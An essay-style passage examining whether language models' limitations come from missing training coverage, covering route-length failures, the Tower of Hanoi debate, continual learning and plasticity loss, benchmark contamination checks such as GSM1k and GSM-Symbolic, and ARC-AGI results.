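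On maps where they had never seen a shortest route, the models succeeded more than 90% of the time when the routes were no longer than those in training. This is good evidence that they had learned a rule for finding routes rather than memorized a list. But success fell sharply on longer routes, even on the training map.

To find out why, the researchers cut each long route into two halves, both short enough to be within the training range, and gave the model the halves separately:

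| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One half correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route correct when both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

In the longer group, the models got 53% of whole routes right. If their error rate per step had been constant, that figure would have been about 80%, roughly how often they got both halves right. The error rate per step rose with length, from roughly 0.6–0.7% in the half-routes to 1.0% in routes of 21 to 30 steps and 1.8% in routes of 31 to 40. The models had learned a rule that carried over to new maps but only partly to greater lengths.

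Adding a few routes of 32 or 34 steps, equal to about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90% with no other changes to the data. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps did little, even in much larger amounts, and adding 80-step routes made the results worse. So the failure isn't strictly a structural limit, but the added routes may have helped just by improving coverage of lengths near 30. The result would be stronger evidence against a structural limit if the same few examples had also improved success at 60 steps.

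Training on more questions improved performance on new maps more than training on more answers to each question. With the same small budget, models trained on many different questions with one answer each succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 82% for models trained on fewer questions with up to 32 answers each. Beyond a certain point, adding hundreds of thousands of questions brought almost no gain.

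Reinforcement learning prevented the decline that came from imitating the same examples for too long, but it never beat the best model trained by imitation. Using extra computation to generate ten routes and keep the shortest helped somewhat more. This raised success at every route length, but success still fell steeply as routes got longer.

These results apply to small models that can't reason in writing. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped models that work with both images and text on longer routes through real maps, where imitation brought only limited gains. The researchers attribute this to better step-by-step planning, which the models in the grid experiment had no chance to do.

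### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, brought the argument about length to a wide audience. They gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

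In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus saw the results as confirming his view that neural networks generalize within their training data but break down outside it. Claude solved the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. A shortage of training data is an unlikely cause, because programs that solve the puzzle are widely available online.

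The seven-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 127 moves. If a single mistake ruins the solution, a success rate below 80% means an error rate of at least about 0.18% per move. At 0.18%, the model would solve the four-disc puzzle, which takes 15 moves, 97% of the time. So the same small error rate can look like mastery on an easy test and a serious weakness on a harder one. A model that often makes 127 correct moves in a row has also probably learned something very close to the rule.

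But small errors at a constant rate probably don't explain the whole fall. With an error rate of 0.18% per move, Claude would solve about 64% of the eight-disc puzzles, which take 255 moves, but it solved almost none. Unless its seven-disc score was far below 80%, something must have changed as the solution got longer. Its error rate per move may have risen, as it did in the route experiment, or it may have stopped listing moves.

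Alex Lawsen favored the latter kind of explanation in his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He argued that models ran into output limits and sometimes stated that they were cutting the list of moves short. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models did well on much larger puzzles. He also found that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so no model could have solved them. His point about output limits is strongest for tall towers, since the 255 moves needed for an eight-disk tower should fit easily into a long answer.

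Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, told Marcus that models did no better when the prompt included the solution method and they only had to follow it. He took this as evidence that the models' process isn't logical. But the models may have already known the method and had trouble carrying it out hundreds of times, which would explain the result at least as well. In that case, telling them the method again wouldn't help, and neither would more training text that explains it.

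Marcus concedes that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but argues that people invented computers for this reason and that an AI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. That is a fair standard for a product, but a model can meet it by writing and running a short program. Marcus objects that models don't do even this reliably. A model's failure to list all 255 moves without a program doesn't show whether he is right, because his objection is about how well models use tools.

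### Why a released model doesn't keep what it learns

People can learn new skills throughout their lives, but most current AI systems lack this capacity for continual learning, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes. When a colleague corrects an AI assistant's invoices, the correction is only in the model's context (the text it can currently read) and does not change its parameters.

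*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, compares this with the human brain. The hippocampus stores memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so new memories don't automatically overwrite older ones. The neocortex learns more gradually, rather like a neural network in training. Current language models have nothing that does the job of the hippocampus.

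This limit doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as people use it, but new training can overwrite old knowledge (catastrophic forgetting), and the network can gradually lose its ability to learn (loss of plasticity).

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured loss of plasticity in transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting vocabulary embeddings. The models trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese was always new to the model.

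At first, practice with other languages made the larger models faster at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model got slower. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters took seven. The decline began after about this many blocks of 5 billion tokens, where *P* is the number of parameters:

*T* = 0.000013 × *P*^0.8269

The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with one billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion. A model ten times larger can train on only 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline, so increasing model size delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

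More data makes this weakness worse. Three small models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also declined eventually, so abrupt switching between languages isn't the only cause. The predictions for larger models agree with earlier work, which found that one-billion-parameter models became harder to adapt after training on more than 2 trillion tokens but found no consistent sign of this in seven-billion-parameter models.

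The practical importance is less clear. The changes were small, often a percent or two in the researchers' measure of learning speed, and the formula is based on only eight models. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the formula predicts that the decline would start at about 81 trillion tokens, well beyond the 30 trillion that Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1. This figure is only a rough guide because it relies on a 300-fold extrapolation, but it suggests that loss of plasticity is a bigger threat to a model that keeps learning for years than to one its developer trains once and replaces.

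Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause of the decline. In some models, many units in one layer became nearly inactive, and some attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, began to spread their attention almost evenly across those tokens. Neither change matched the decline in every model. Possible remedies include resetting inactive units and using stronger weight decay, the pressure toward small parameters that drives grokking, but the researchers didn't test them in this experiment.

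### Can notes and new versions replace continual learning?

Some people think models can learn a job without changing their parameters. *When Memories Get Good* describes a hypothetical model that can read a million tokens at once and writes useful notes about its work. Suppose each task takes up half of those tokens and produces 1,000 tokens of notes. At ten tasks a day, the notes would take 50 days to fill the other half, and by then the developer may have released a better model. On this view, the model learns the job from its notes and becomes more intelligent when the developer releases a new version.

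*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this approach to building airplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. But it also cautions that contexts remain limited by memory and computing costs, and that a model may have trouble finding the right information in a very long one.

In the reversal experiments, models that couldn't reverse a fact learned in training could easily do so when the fact was in the prompt. This is some evidence that a note in the prompt can be more useful than the same sentence in the training data. A note is also enough for a lesson like "we put the date first on invoices".

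Skills that people learn through long practice are harder to put in a note. The Vietnamese test used 5 billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context 5,000 times. A large model that already knows many languages would need far fewer, but some skills may still require more examples than fit in a context. Retraining can teach these skills, but only months later, and only if somebody collects the examples and the developer includes them as additional training data.

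In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel took AI companies' spending on specially built training environments, which teach models to use web browsers and Excel, as evidence that models can't learn on the job. If models could soon pick up such skills by themselves, he reasoned, the spending would be pointless. The argument is weaker than it looks, because people who learn well on the job still go to school first, and teaching a common skill once before release can be cheaper than having millions of copies learn it separately. It is stronger for skills that only one company needs, since no developer will build a training environment for each of them.

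### If a new design is necessary

A limit that only a new design can remove may not last long. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which predicts that a situation will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If something has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single interval, and an advance of that size wouldn't necessarily fix the limit in question. But it is a good reason not to assume that a limit of current models will still be there in the 2040s.

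| Limit | More data | Larger model | Longer reasoning | Tools | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps before an answer | No, if the conjecture holds | More layers extend the range, but width helps little | Yes, in principle | Yes, if a program can do the task | Some recurrent designs can, with suitable training |
| Failure on longer problems | Partly, with examples near the required length | May help by lowering the error per step | Helps if the model catches its mistakes | Yes, if a program can do the task | Helped small models on StateBench |
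| No learning after release | No, until the next version | No | Only within the current context | Partly, through saved notes | Possibly, if the model can update itself without forgetting |
| Loss of plasticity | Makes it worse | Delays it | No | Notes reduce the need for further training | Possibly, for example by resetting inactive units |

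## How can a test tell a removed limitation from better coverage?

Suppose a model gets 60% of a 1,000-question test right, and 200 of the questions then leak into the training data for its successor. If the successor memorizes those 200 and is otherwise no better, its score rises to 68%. It could also reach 68% because the developer trained it on thousands of similar questions, or because it became better at the underlying skill. The score is the same in all three cases, but users should expect a similar improvement on unfamiliar tasks only in the last one.

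Researchers try to tell a removed limitation from better coverage by changing the test questions, searching the training data or examining the model's internal workings. Each method rules out only some of the possible explanations for a model's improvement.

### Leaks and training aimed at the test

One way to look for contamination is to hide an answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Many wrong options would fit, so a model that supplies the exact one has probably seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. The method can give false alarms when the options follow a pattern, since a model could guess that 40 comes after 10, 20 and 30 without having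 seen the question.

Another sign that a test may have leaked into training data is that scores on it rise more after its release than scores on other benchmarks do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a check of this kind. But developers can also cause such a rise without any leak, by choosing training data that resembles the test.

In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast benchmark-aligned data, which concentrates on patterns useful for a test, with coverage-expanding data, which adds variety. A "benchmark shadow" is a gain on targeted tests without a proportional gain elsewhere. They trained a 600-million-parameter model four times, on about 1.2 trillion tokens each time. In two runs, they narrowed the data for the first half of training and went back to the varied data for the second half.

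They then examined the model's weight matrices, the tables that hold its parameters. For each matrix, they calculated an exponent that summarizes its structure. Values between 2 and 6 are usually associated with good training.

| Training run | Matrices in the good range at the end |
|---|---|
| Varied data throughout | 78.6% |
| Varied data, different learning-rate schedule | 61.2% |
| First half: a tenth of the data, repeated ten times | 81.3% |
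| First half: text rewritten in simpler, more common forms | 77.2% |

*Benchmark Shadows* concludes that narrowing the variety of the text does more lasting damage than repeating it. Some of its layer-by-layer measurements support this, but the overall difference is small (77.2% versus 78.6%), and changing the learning rate had a much larger effect than changing the data. Repetition and simplification are also only rough imitations of benchmark-aligned data. More importantly, the comparison of the four runs includes statistics about the weights but no test scores, so it doesn't show that training aimed at a test raises the score more than it improves other abilities.

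The paper's evidence about test scores comes from finished models. AndesVL-4B, a model that works with images and text, scored 87.8 on a test of reading charts, compared with 84.6 for Qwen3-VL-4B. On a test of visual mathematics, it scored 27.1, compared with Qwen's 51.6. Training aimed at charts and documents would produce this uneven pattern, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers describe the link as an association.

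### Freshly written twins

If a model has memorized a test, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied this idea to GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the two sets for the number of steps and the size of the answers, and kept the new problems private.

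The comparison works only if GSM1k isn't harder than GSM8K. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication or were trained only on older data also did about equally well on both. The GSM1k problems are therefore no harder, and may be slightly easier.

The most affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most Mistral models, had a gap at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 had little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K questions also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some of the questions had leaked into the training data. But even the models with large gaps could solve many new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still got more than half of GSM1k right.

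Leading developers may have filtered their data better. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they think the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. They think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if the test has leaked into its training data. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on a single family of models.

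Comparing scores on an old test and a newly written twin controls for memorized questions but not for coverage. A new problem about buying six shares at $40 is still much like thousands of older problems about buying apples or tickets. A model that knows only the common types of school problem would pass both tests, so a small gap between its scores doesn't show that it could handle an uncommon type.

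### Changing the names, numbers and details

Researchers can also alter the original questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. They also tested adding a detail that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as some of the fruit in a counting problem being smaller than average, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

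The result for names and numbers is weaker than it first appeared. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. It also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One of the eight, phi-2, no longer had a significant drop when it could write a program to do the calculations, so its problem was probably weak arithmetic.

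A change that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and 100 original questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 100 questions will typically be off by three or four points by chance. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the leading models had the weakness.

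For newer models, there are scores from Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*. They compared GSM8K with several altered versions, including GSM-Plus, an existing set that adds distractions and changes some of the calculations. They also had language models rewrite each problem as a different story with the same numbers and answer. For example, a problem about a spreading plague became one about a spreading rumor. The table gives the change in accuracy from GSM8K, in percentage points:

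| Alteration | o3 | GPT-5, medium reasoning | Average of 14 model settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.2 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | −2.2 | −1.3 | −2.4 |
| GSM-Plus | −5.1 | −3.8 | −5.4 |
| New story | −3.4 | −2.6 | −4.0 |
| GSM-Plus and new story | −9.8 | −9.1 | −13.5 |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem now makes little difference to accuracy. Accuracy drops more when the story is new, but the way the researchers chose the problems probably exaggerates this drop. They had three other models answer every rewritten problem, then discarded many of the problems on which all three agreed, because those might be too easy. They didn't filter the original problems this way.

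A filter like this can lower a model's score by itself. Suppose a model gets 99% of 80 easy problems right and 79% of 20 hard ones, for an overall score of 95%. Removing 60 of the easy problems lowers the score to 89%, although the model hasn't changed. Some of the new stories also require an extra step. In one problem, a shopper has $11 left out of $1,100. In a rewritten version, she has 1% left, and the model must work out the amount.

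Singh and colleagues did find a more direct sign of memorization. Some rewrites had changed the numbers by mistake, and models sometimes still gave the answer to the original problem. When the researchers applied the method to other tests, accuracy fell by 5% on one from 2022 but hardly at all on two from 2024 and 2025. This fits contamination, since older tests have had more time to leak into training data, but the tests also cover different skills.

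Irrelevant details also seem to be less of a problem than before. On the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the prompt included distracting material. The stronger models also mostly handled changes in wording and format. But results depend on the test and the models. Zhao, Hu and colleagues concluded in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) that models still relied heavily on superficial cues, such as the length of the answer options.

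Rewording can make a question harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. *CleanScore* (2026) notes that on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, models that had never seen the questions scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases. A fair comparison of scores on original and reworded questions has to subtract the drop for such a clean model. Even the corrected check can miss contamination. In an experiment that *CleanScore* describes, models trained on leaked paraphrases had a drop about nine points smaller than a clean model's. A model whose training data contained reworded test questions, as Olmo 3's did, could therefore pass the check.

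### The problem of Alice's brother

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of this problem, each with different small numbers. They ran each version at least 30 times, so one lucky or unlucky answer made little difference.

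GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version of the problem and almost never on another. A model that had learned the rule "add one to Alice's sisters" would do equally well on all four versions. The models had no such trouble with easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, so they were able to read the problem and do the addition. An earlier version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), found that adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised accuracy, although the word "she" already made this clear.

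The researchers say that adults, and arguably children, can easily solve the problem. That is surely true of most adults, but it is a judgment, not a measured baseline like GSM1k's. Having one would matter more for the study's longer problems about cousins, aunts and colleagues, where people also make mistakes.

A test needs new variations because a model may have trained on the published ones. The problem became public in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later. The model solved all four versions almost perfectly, including when Bob replaced Alice. It did much worse on an unpublished version that involved both Alice and Bob, though the solution was very similar. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the problem had leaked into Claude's training data. When they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem, it showed the same pattern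 of success and failure. A leak could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't prove that one occurred.

The reasoning models of early 2025 did better, though many were still erratic. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time and o1-mini 53%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but 0.3% on the friends problem. The strongest closed models, o3-mini and o1-preview, averaged above 70% across three versions, and their accuracy changed little when the numbers in the problem changed. The researchers couldn't rule out that these models had been trained on similar problems.

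The most encouraging result came from s1.1-32B, whose developers had trained it on a small set of worked reasoning examples unrelated to Alice. It solved 70% of the friends problems. Coverage of this problem can't easily explain that score, so learning to reason in writing probably reduced the model's errors on unfamiliar problems. But the improvement came from a small amount of specialized data, so it is poor evidence about the effect of a larger corpus.

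### Changing the rules

Changing the rule is a harder test than changing the numbers. In base 9, you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten, so 25 + 38 is 64. A model that has memorized ordinary sums will tend to answer 63, while one that has learned how carrying works only has to carry at nine.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, first released in 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested models on 11 tasks with altered rules, including arithmetic in other bases and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and the other models usually had some success but did much worse than under the standard rules. To check whether a model had understood the change, the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next when counting in the new base.

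It is hard to know how large a drop to expect. People who add well in base 10 are slower and less accurate in base 9 because they have practiced only base 10, so a drop doesn't show that a model has no general method. The evidence is stronger if the model understands the new rule, has room to write out its steps and still gives the base-10 answer. Once a test is public, a later model may also do better simply because it trained on similar problems, and base-9 sums are easy to generate. Some tests, such as ARC-AGI, use puzzles that aren't variants of familiar tasks.

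Altered tests can also misrepresent progress between models. *A2RBench* (2026) contains abstract puzzles and versions of them with different symbols. On a subset of 108 puzzles, GPT-5 scored 38% and used about 3,200 tokens on average, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 23% and used about 1,000. The study attributes the difference mainly to how much the models reasoned and which strategies they used. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of training data therefore has to allow both models the same amount of reasoning.

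### How common is the topic in the training data?

If a model has learned to multiply, its accuracy shouldn't depend on how often the numbers appear in its training data. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues tested this in 2022 on open models trained on the Pile, a public corpus. They compared the models' accuracy with how often each number appeared in the corpus. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth.

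Such a difference suggests that the model depends on familiar cases, but common numbers are also smaller and rounder, which makes them easier to multiply. A fairer test would compare numbers of the same size that differ only in frequency. In 2023, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues ran a similar test with a cipher, keeping the procedure the same and changing only how likely the decoded message was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages that were ordinary sentences and 13% of those that were improbable strings of words.

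This method requires access to the corpus or a good substitute for it. For closed models, researchers can compare results on well-known material with results on material they have just made. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026) did this with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models predicted how well four algorithms that estimate which variables in a dataset affect which others would perform on 13 datasets. Nine of the datasets are well known, and the researchers generated the other four. Each prediction was a range, which counted as right if it contained the average result of 100 runs.

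The models' predicted ranges were right 15.9% of the time, compared with 36.5% for ranges picked at random. This is a poor result, but the measure rewards wide ranges. A model that always predicted "between 0% and 100%" for accuracy would be right every time, whatever the algorithm.

The models did better on the famous datasets (17.7%) than on the new ones (11.7%), which the researchers take as a sign of memorization. Dataset size is a plausible alternative explanation. Success on the new datasets fell from 20.3% with 12 variables to 6.2% with 60, so the models did better on the smallest new dataset than on the famous ones as a group.

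Claude, the best of the eight models, was right on 36% of the predictions for famous datasets and 47% for new ones, the opposite of what memorization would produce. Venkatesh and colleagues still suspect memorization, because Claude did worse on the new datasets with one particularly well-documented algorithm. But that comparison rests on only 16 predictions for the new datasets. Claude got five right, and would have got seven or eight if it had matched its success rate with the same algorithm on the famous datasets. The study is good evidence that these models were bad at the task, but it provides only weak evidence about why.

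### Tracing answers and looking inside the model

Word-for-word search can find the source of a copied answer but misses paraphrases. An answer may also depend on many documents that don't contain it. Influence functions are meant to identify such documents by estimating how much more or less likely the answer would have been if a given document had been given more weight in training.

Laura Ruis and colleagues used this method in 2024 on two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining data. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line, they tended to show how to do that kind of problem, with a formula or a piece of code, but usually didn't contain the answer. The same documents influenced the models' answers to many questions of that kind. This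 is some of the best evidence that models learn methods as well as answers from their training data.

But influence scores are approximations, and the sample was a small part of the full corpus, so the unsearched part could have contained an answer. The result also doesn't show how far a learned method extends. A model that learned to calculate slopes from a hundred code examples might still fail on a slope problem presented in an unusual way.

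The most direct approach is to look for the rule inside the model. Nanda and colleagues did this for the small network that learned clock arithmetic, and could explain why its method works for every pair of numbers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Some of the same components were also active in text without a written sum, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume.

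Claude's method of addition has features of both memorization and a general rule. A table of last digits has only 100 entries, which a model can easily memorize, yet it gives the right last digit for every sum of whole numbers. To show that a model depends on a mechanism, researchers have to disable or change the mechanism and see whether the answers change as expected. Even then, they have explained only the examples they studied, and the model may handle longer numbers in another way. This work is also too slow for checking thousands of skills in a large model.

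### The gap and the ratio

Suppose a model gets 80% of familiar problems right and 50% of altered ones. Its successor gets 95% and 70%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 25, so the successor seems to depend less on familiarity. But its failure rates are 5% and 30%, compared with 20% and 50% before. An altered problem used to be 2.5 times as likely to fail as a familiar one and is now six times as likely. Two other possible successors help with interpreting these figures:

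| Model | Familiar problems right | Altered problems right | Gap | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| Successor in the example | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 6 |
| Improves only on familiar problems | 95% | 50% | 45 points | 10 |
| Halves both failure rates | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 2.5 |

The gap measures how many more failures users see when problems are altered. In 1,000 altered problems, the successor in the example fails 250 more times than in 1,000 familiar ones. The gap is useful for estimating the consequences of failures, but it has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, even if familiarity matters as much as before. The last model in the table has half the original gap only because it makes half as many mistakes on both familiar and altered problems.

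The ratio measures how unevenly the remaining failures are spread between familiar and altered problems. If users bring equal numbers of each, altered problems account for 71% of the original model's failures and 86% of its successor's. When the ratio is high, success on familiar problems is a bad guide to success on altered ones. But the ratio can rise even while the model improves on altered problems. In the example, the limitation became smaller, since failures on altered problems fell from 50% to 30%, but the ratio rose because failures on familiar problems fell by a larger proportion.

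Someone who saw only the gap would conclude that familiarity matters less than before, and someone who saw only the ratio might conclude that the model had made no progress on altered problems. It is safest to publish both failure rates, since readers can calculate the gap and the ratio from them.

The ratio also becomes unreliable when failures on familiar problems are rare. With 200 problems of each kind, the successor would fail on 10 familiar problems and 60 altered ones. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 3 to 11 for the ratio and 18 to 32 points for the gap. The figures for o3 imply that it failed on roughly 2% of GSM8K and 4% of GSM-Symbolic, so its failure rate was about twice as high on GSM-Symbolic even though the gap was only two points. At such low rates, a few ambiguous or faulty questions could change the ratio a lot.

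Neither figure corrects for difficulty. If people also fail on altered problems 2.5 times as often as on familiar ones, the original model's ratio may come from the altered problems being harder rather than from dependence on its training data. Having people take both versions, as they did for GSM1k, helps to separate these explanations.

### A procedure for testing the effect of data

These methods work best together, and a developer who controls the training data can combine them in an experiment. For example, the experiment could test whether more data makes a model better at following a stated rule that conflicts with the usual one.

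1. **Fix the kind of failure in advance.** The researchers write down what counts as a failure and how large an improvement would matter, for example a fall in the failure rate on unfamiliar rules from 40% to below 30%. Otherwise, they could choose whichever failures had happened to disappear.

2. **Hold out whole kinds of task.** Removing the exact test questions isn't enough. If the test includes arithmetic in base 9, the researchers remove all arithmetic in unusual bases from the training data, including reworded problems. They do the same for other kinds of altered rule, such as variants of chess.

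3. **Vary only the data.** As in a useful bet between Alexander and Marcus, the two models differ only in their pretraining data. Both train for the same number of steps, but one gets the larger and more varied corpus and the other rereads its smaller one. Several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance.

4. **Compare the two error rates.** Both models answer familiar and held-out problems, with the same limit on reasoning and no tools. The larger corpus has reduced the limitation only if it lowers the error on the held-out kinds. With about 350 held-out problems per model, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%.

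5. **Retest with variations written after training.** Someone who hasn't seen the training data writes new problems of the held-out kinds. A model that passes the original test but fails these has probably benefited from something the researchers forgot to remove.

Holding out tasks at different distances from the training data would give a fuller answer. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) distinguishes between applying a known skill to an unfamiliar problem, combining skills in a new way and discovering a new strategy. In its experiments, further training brought notable gains in the first, limited gains in the second and little or no gain in the third. An average over all the held-out tasks would have hidden these differences.

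A failure on held-out tasks doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model with two competing behaviors. One was to answer questions labeled A and refuse those labeled B, and the other was the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero because the model refused them all. The setup is artificial, but the result is a good reason to count refusals separately from wrong answers and to present held-out problems in several formats.

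Outsiders can't carry out the second and third steps on a closed model. They can still choose a kind of failure, write new variations after each release and publish both error rates. Over several releases, this would show whether the limitation was shrinking, but not whether data, reasoning or model size was responsible.

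## What do tasks without precedent in the training data show?

Outsiders can't remove anything from a closed model's training data, but they can test the model on tasks that have no precedent in it. The two best sources of such tasks are ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that each follow their own rule, and the open mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026.

### A new rule for every puzzle

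Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that any black squares fully enclosed by green lines are now yellow. Finding this rule takes no specialist knowledge, and knowing it helps little with the next puzzle.

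People don't find the puzzles trivial. The average person solved roughly 60% of the harder puzzles in version 1, and about the same share of version 2, which came out in March 2025. At least two people solved every puzzle in version 2. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, managed about 5% of version 1. Later models did far better:

| Version | Date | Model | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
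| 1 | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 88% | About $4,500 per puzzle |
| 1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | About $12 per puzzle |
| 2 | April 2025 | o3 | 3% | Under $1 per puzzle |
| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% | About $16 per puzzle |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% | About $14 per puzzle |
| 3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with its own notes | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |
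| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory tools | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole test |

Practice on similar puzzles explains part of the rise in scores on version 1. In a 2024 competition, small models scored above 50% after training on large numbers of generated puzzles and then on the example pairs of each test puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on about three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. Search helped too, raising the preview's score from 76% with six attempts per puzzle to 88% with 172 times as much computing power. The much larger jump, from GPT-4o's 5% to the preview's 76%, came from some mixture of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and practice, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects.

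The Decoder credits the gains on version 2 to reasoning models and scaffolding, software that guides a model through repeated attempts and checks. By then, the format was also familiar to models. The organizers give models the grids as digits, without mentioning colors. In late 2025, they noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think was using the puzzles' standard color for each digit in its reasoning. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material, even though the rules of the test puzzles were new to the model.

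### Games without instructions

In March 2026, Chollet (2026) introduced version 3, which replaces the grids with 135 turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things and watching what happens. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a model can't do well by trying everything.

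People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but the leading models of March 2026 scored below 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the games in an unpublished test set. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. The players were about 500 members of the public, and the median for each level includes only those who finished it.

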